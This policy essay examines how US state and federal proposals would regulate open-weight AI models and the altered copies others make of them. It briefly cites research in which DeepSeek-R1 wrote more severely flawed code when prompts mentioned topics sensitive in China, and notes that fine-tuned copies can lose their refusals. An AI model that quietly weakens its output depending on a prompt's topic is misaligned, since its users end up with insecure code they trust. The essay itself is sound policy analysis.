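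The Republican chairs of two House committees have focused on American companies that build on Chinese models. They began in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). In a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledged that companies choose these models for their abilities, low cost and ease of customisation. In their report of 20 November, they called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

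Those recommendations could help where a model endangers its own user, for example by writing insecure code, because a company with a federal contract has a strong reason to obey them. Such a rule would not stop a criminal who downloads the same weights to attack someone else, which is the problem Amodei's tests address.

### A trade of legal protection for open releases

AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes granting this protection to companies that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations.

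The aim is to give developers an alternative to Chinese models, which the institute says made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 151,000 derivatives there. The institute worries mainly that Chinese models might harm their users. It cites research in which DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive in China, but acknowledges no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state.

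Unlike the June order, the proposal would make a favourable review a condition of release. Its effect would depend on what the evaluators tested. If they tested only the model with its refusals intact, they would miss most of the danger, as Dombrowski and colleagues found with Llama and Qwen. A published schedule would also pressure evaluators to approve models in time.

The institute accepts that only a narrow range of models would be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish. In computer security that range may be very narrow, because a model that beats its rivals at programming will probably also be good at finding security flaws, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was even after Moonshot's removals.

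### How state laws define a modified model

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open weights. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require any developer to get approval or any model to pass a particular test.

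A developer counts any fine-tuning it has applied when calculating whether its model exceeds 10²⁶ operations. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that developer itself has used or intends to use. On a natural reading, someone who makes a small change to another company's model does not take on a frontier developer's duties.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is far more compute than an ordinary modifier would use. That much compute would cost about $112 million on the assumptions used earlier for the EU's rules. Under the European Commission's one-third test, someone modifying a model trained with exactly 10²⁶ operations would become its provider after spending about $37 million.

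SB 53's incident-reporting rules also fit closed models better. Reportable incidents include unauthorised access to or modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but Apache 2.0 permits anyone who downloads weights to modify them. A catastrophe caused with an altered copy could still be reportable under another part of the definition, but the developer would first have to find out that its model was involved.

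California's legislature passed a stricter rule, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have remained responsible for versions that others had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. This responsibility would have given them a strong legal reason to test altered versions, and opponents argued that it would discourage companies from publishing weights at all. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they controlled.

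New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53 in most respects. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has added a requirement for independent safety audits. These laws help outsiders see what a developer tested before release, but they do not regulate people who make ordinary modifications.

### The bills before Congress

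In early December 2026, members of Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. The revised bill would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

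For open weights, approval before release is the strongest of these measures, because a power to recall a model achieves little once the weights are published. Regulators would still have to decide which altered versions count as new models. If every fine-tuned copy needed approval, they would receive very many applications from hobbyists and small companies. Reviewing only the original would require testing what others could make from it.

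The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which raises a similar question. A court might have to decide whether an altered copy is still the developer's model, and whether an action is unintended if the person running the copy wanted it.

A ban on publishing weights without approval could also face a constitutional challenge. Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be protected speech, but those arguments may not apply to weights. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, including an open-weight one.

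These bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers and, according to Lau and colleagues, appear eager to examine AI companies.

### When comparable weights appear abroad

A strict American law could not by itself stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model. If American regulators block a release, they deny attackers only the extra help it would give them beyond the best modified version of weights already available abroad, and only until someone there publishes an equivalent. If foreign models are already more useful to attackers, blocking the American one denies them nothing, and people with ordinary uses for it may choose a foreign model instead.

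That baseline is currently high in computer security, because the strongest open-weight models come from China. Mandatory review of a typical American open model would therefore do little to stop hackers. Review would matter much more if an American company released an open model as capable as the best closed ones. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by some months, so blocking such a release might keep that level of ability from attackers for about that long.

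The United States has some influence over foreign developers. Like the EU, it could apply its rules to any company that offers a model on its market. Moonshot sells access to its models as well as publishing the weights, so losing American customers would cost it money. Congress could also bar American hosts such as Hugging Face from carrying highly capable models that have not passed a review, which would mainly hinder casual users. A developer that wanted no American business would have little to lose by ignoring both rules.

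Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because a pandemic would threaten China too. In the meantime, he would restrict sales of advanced chips to make it harder for companies beyond the reach of American law to train powerful models. China's draft export controls on AI for generating malware suggest that its government also sees some dangers in spreading such tools, though sharing that concern is still far from agreeing on who tests what.

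Foreign developers might accept early testing more readily than another government's veto. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 left only four days before the planned release. With the 30 days the June order allows for closed models, testers could try altered versions and report the software flaws they found to the new clearinghouse. Maintainers would have time to fix many of the flaws, though many system owners would not yet have installed the fixes when the weights came out.
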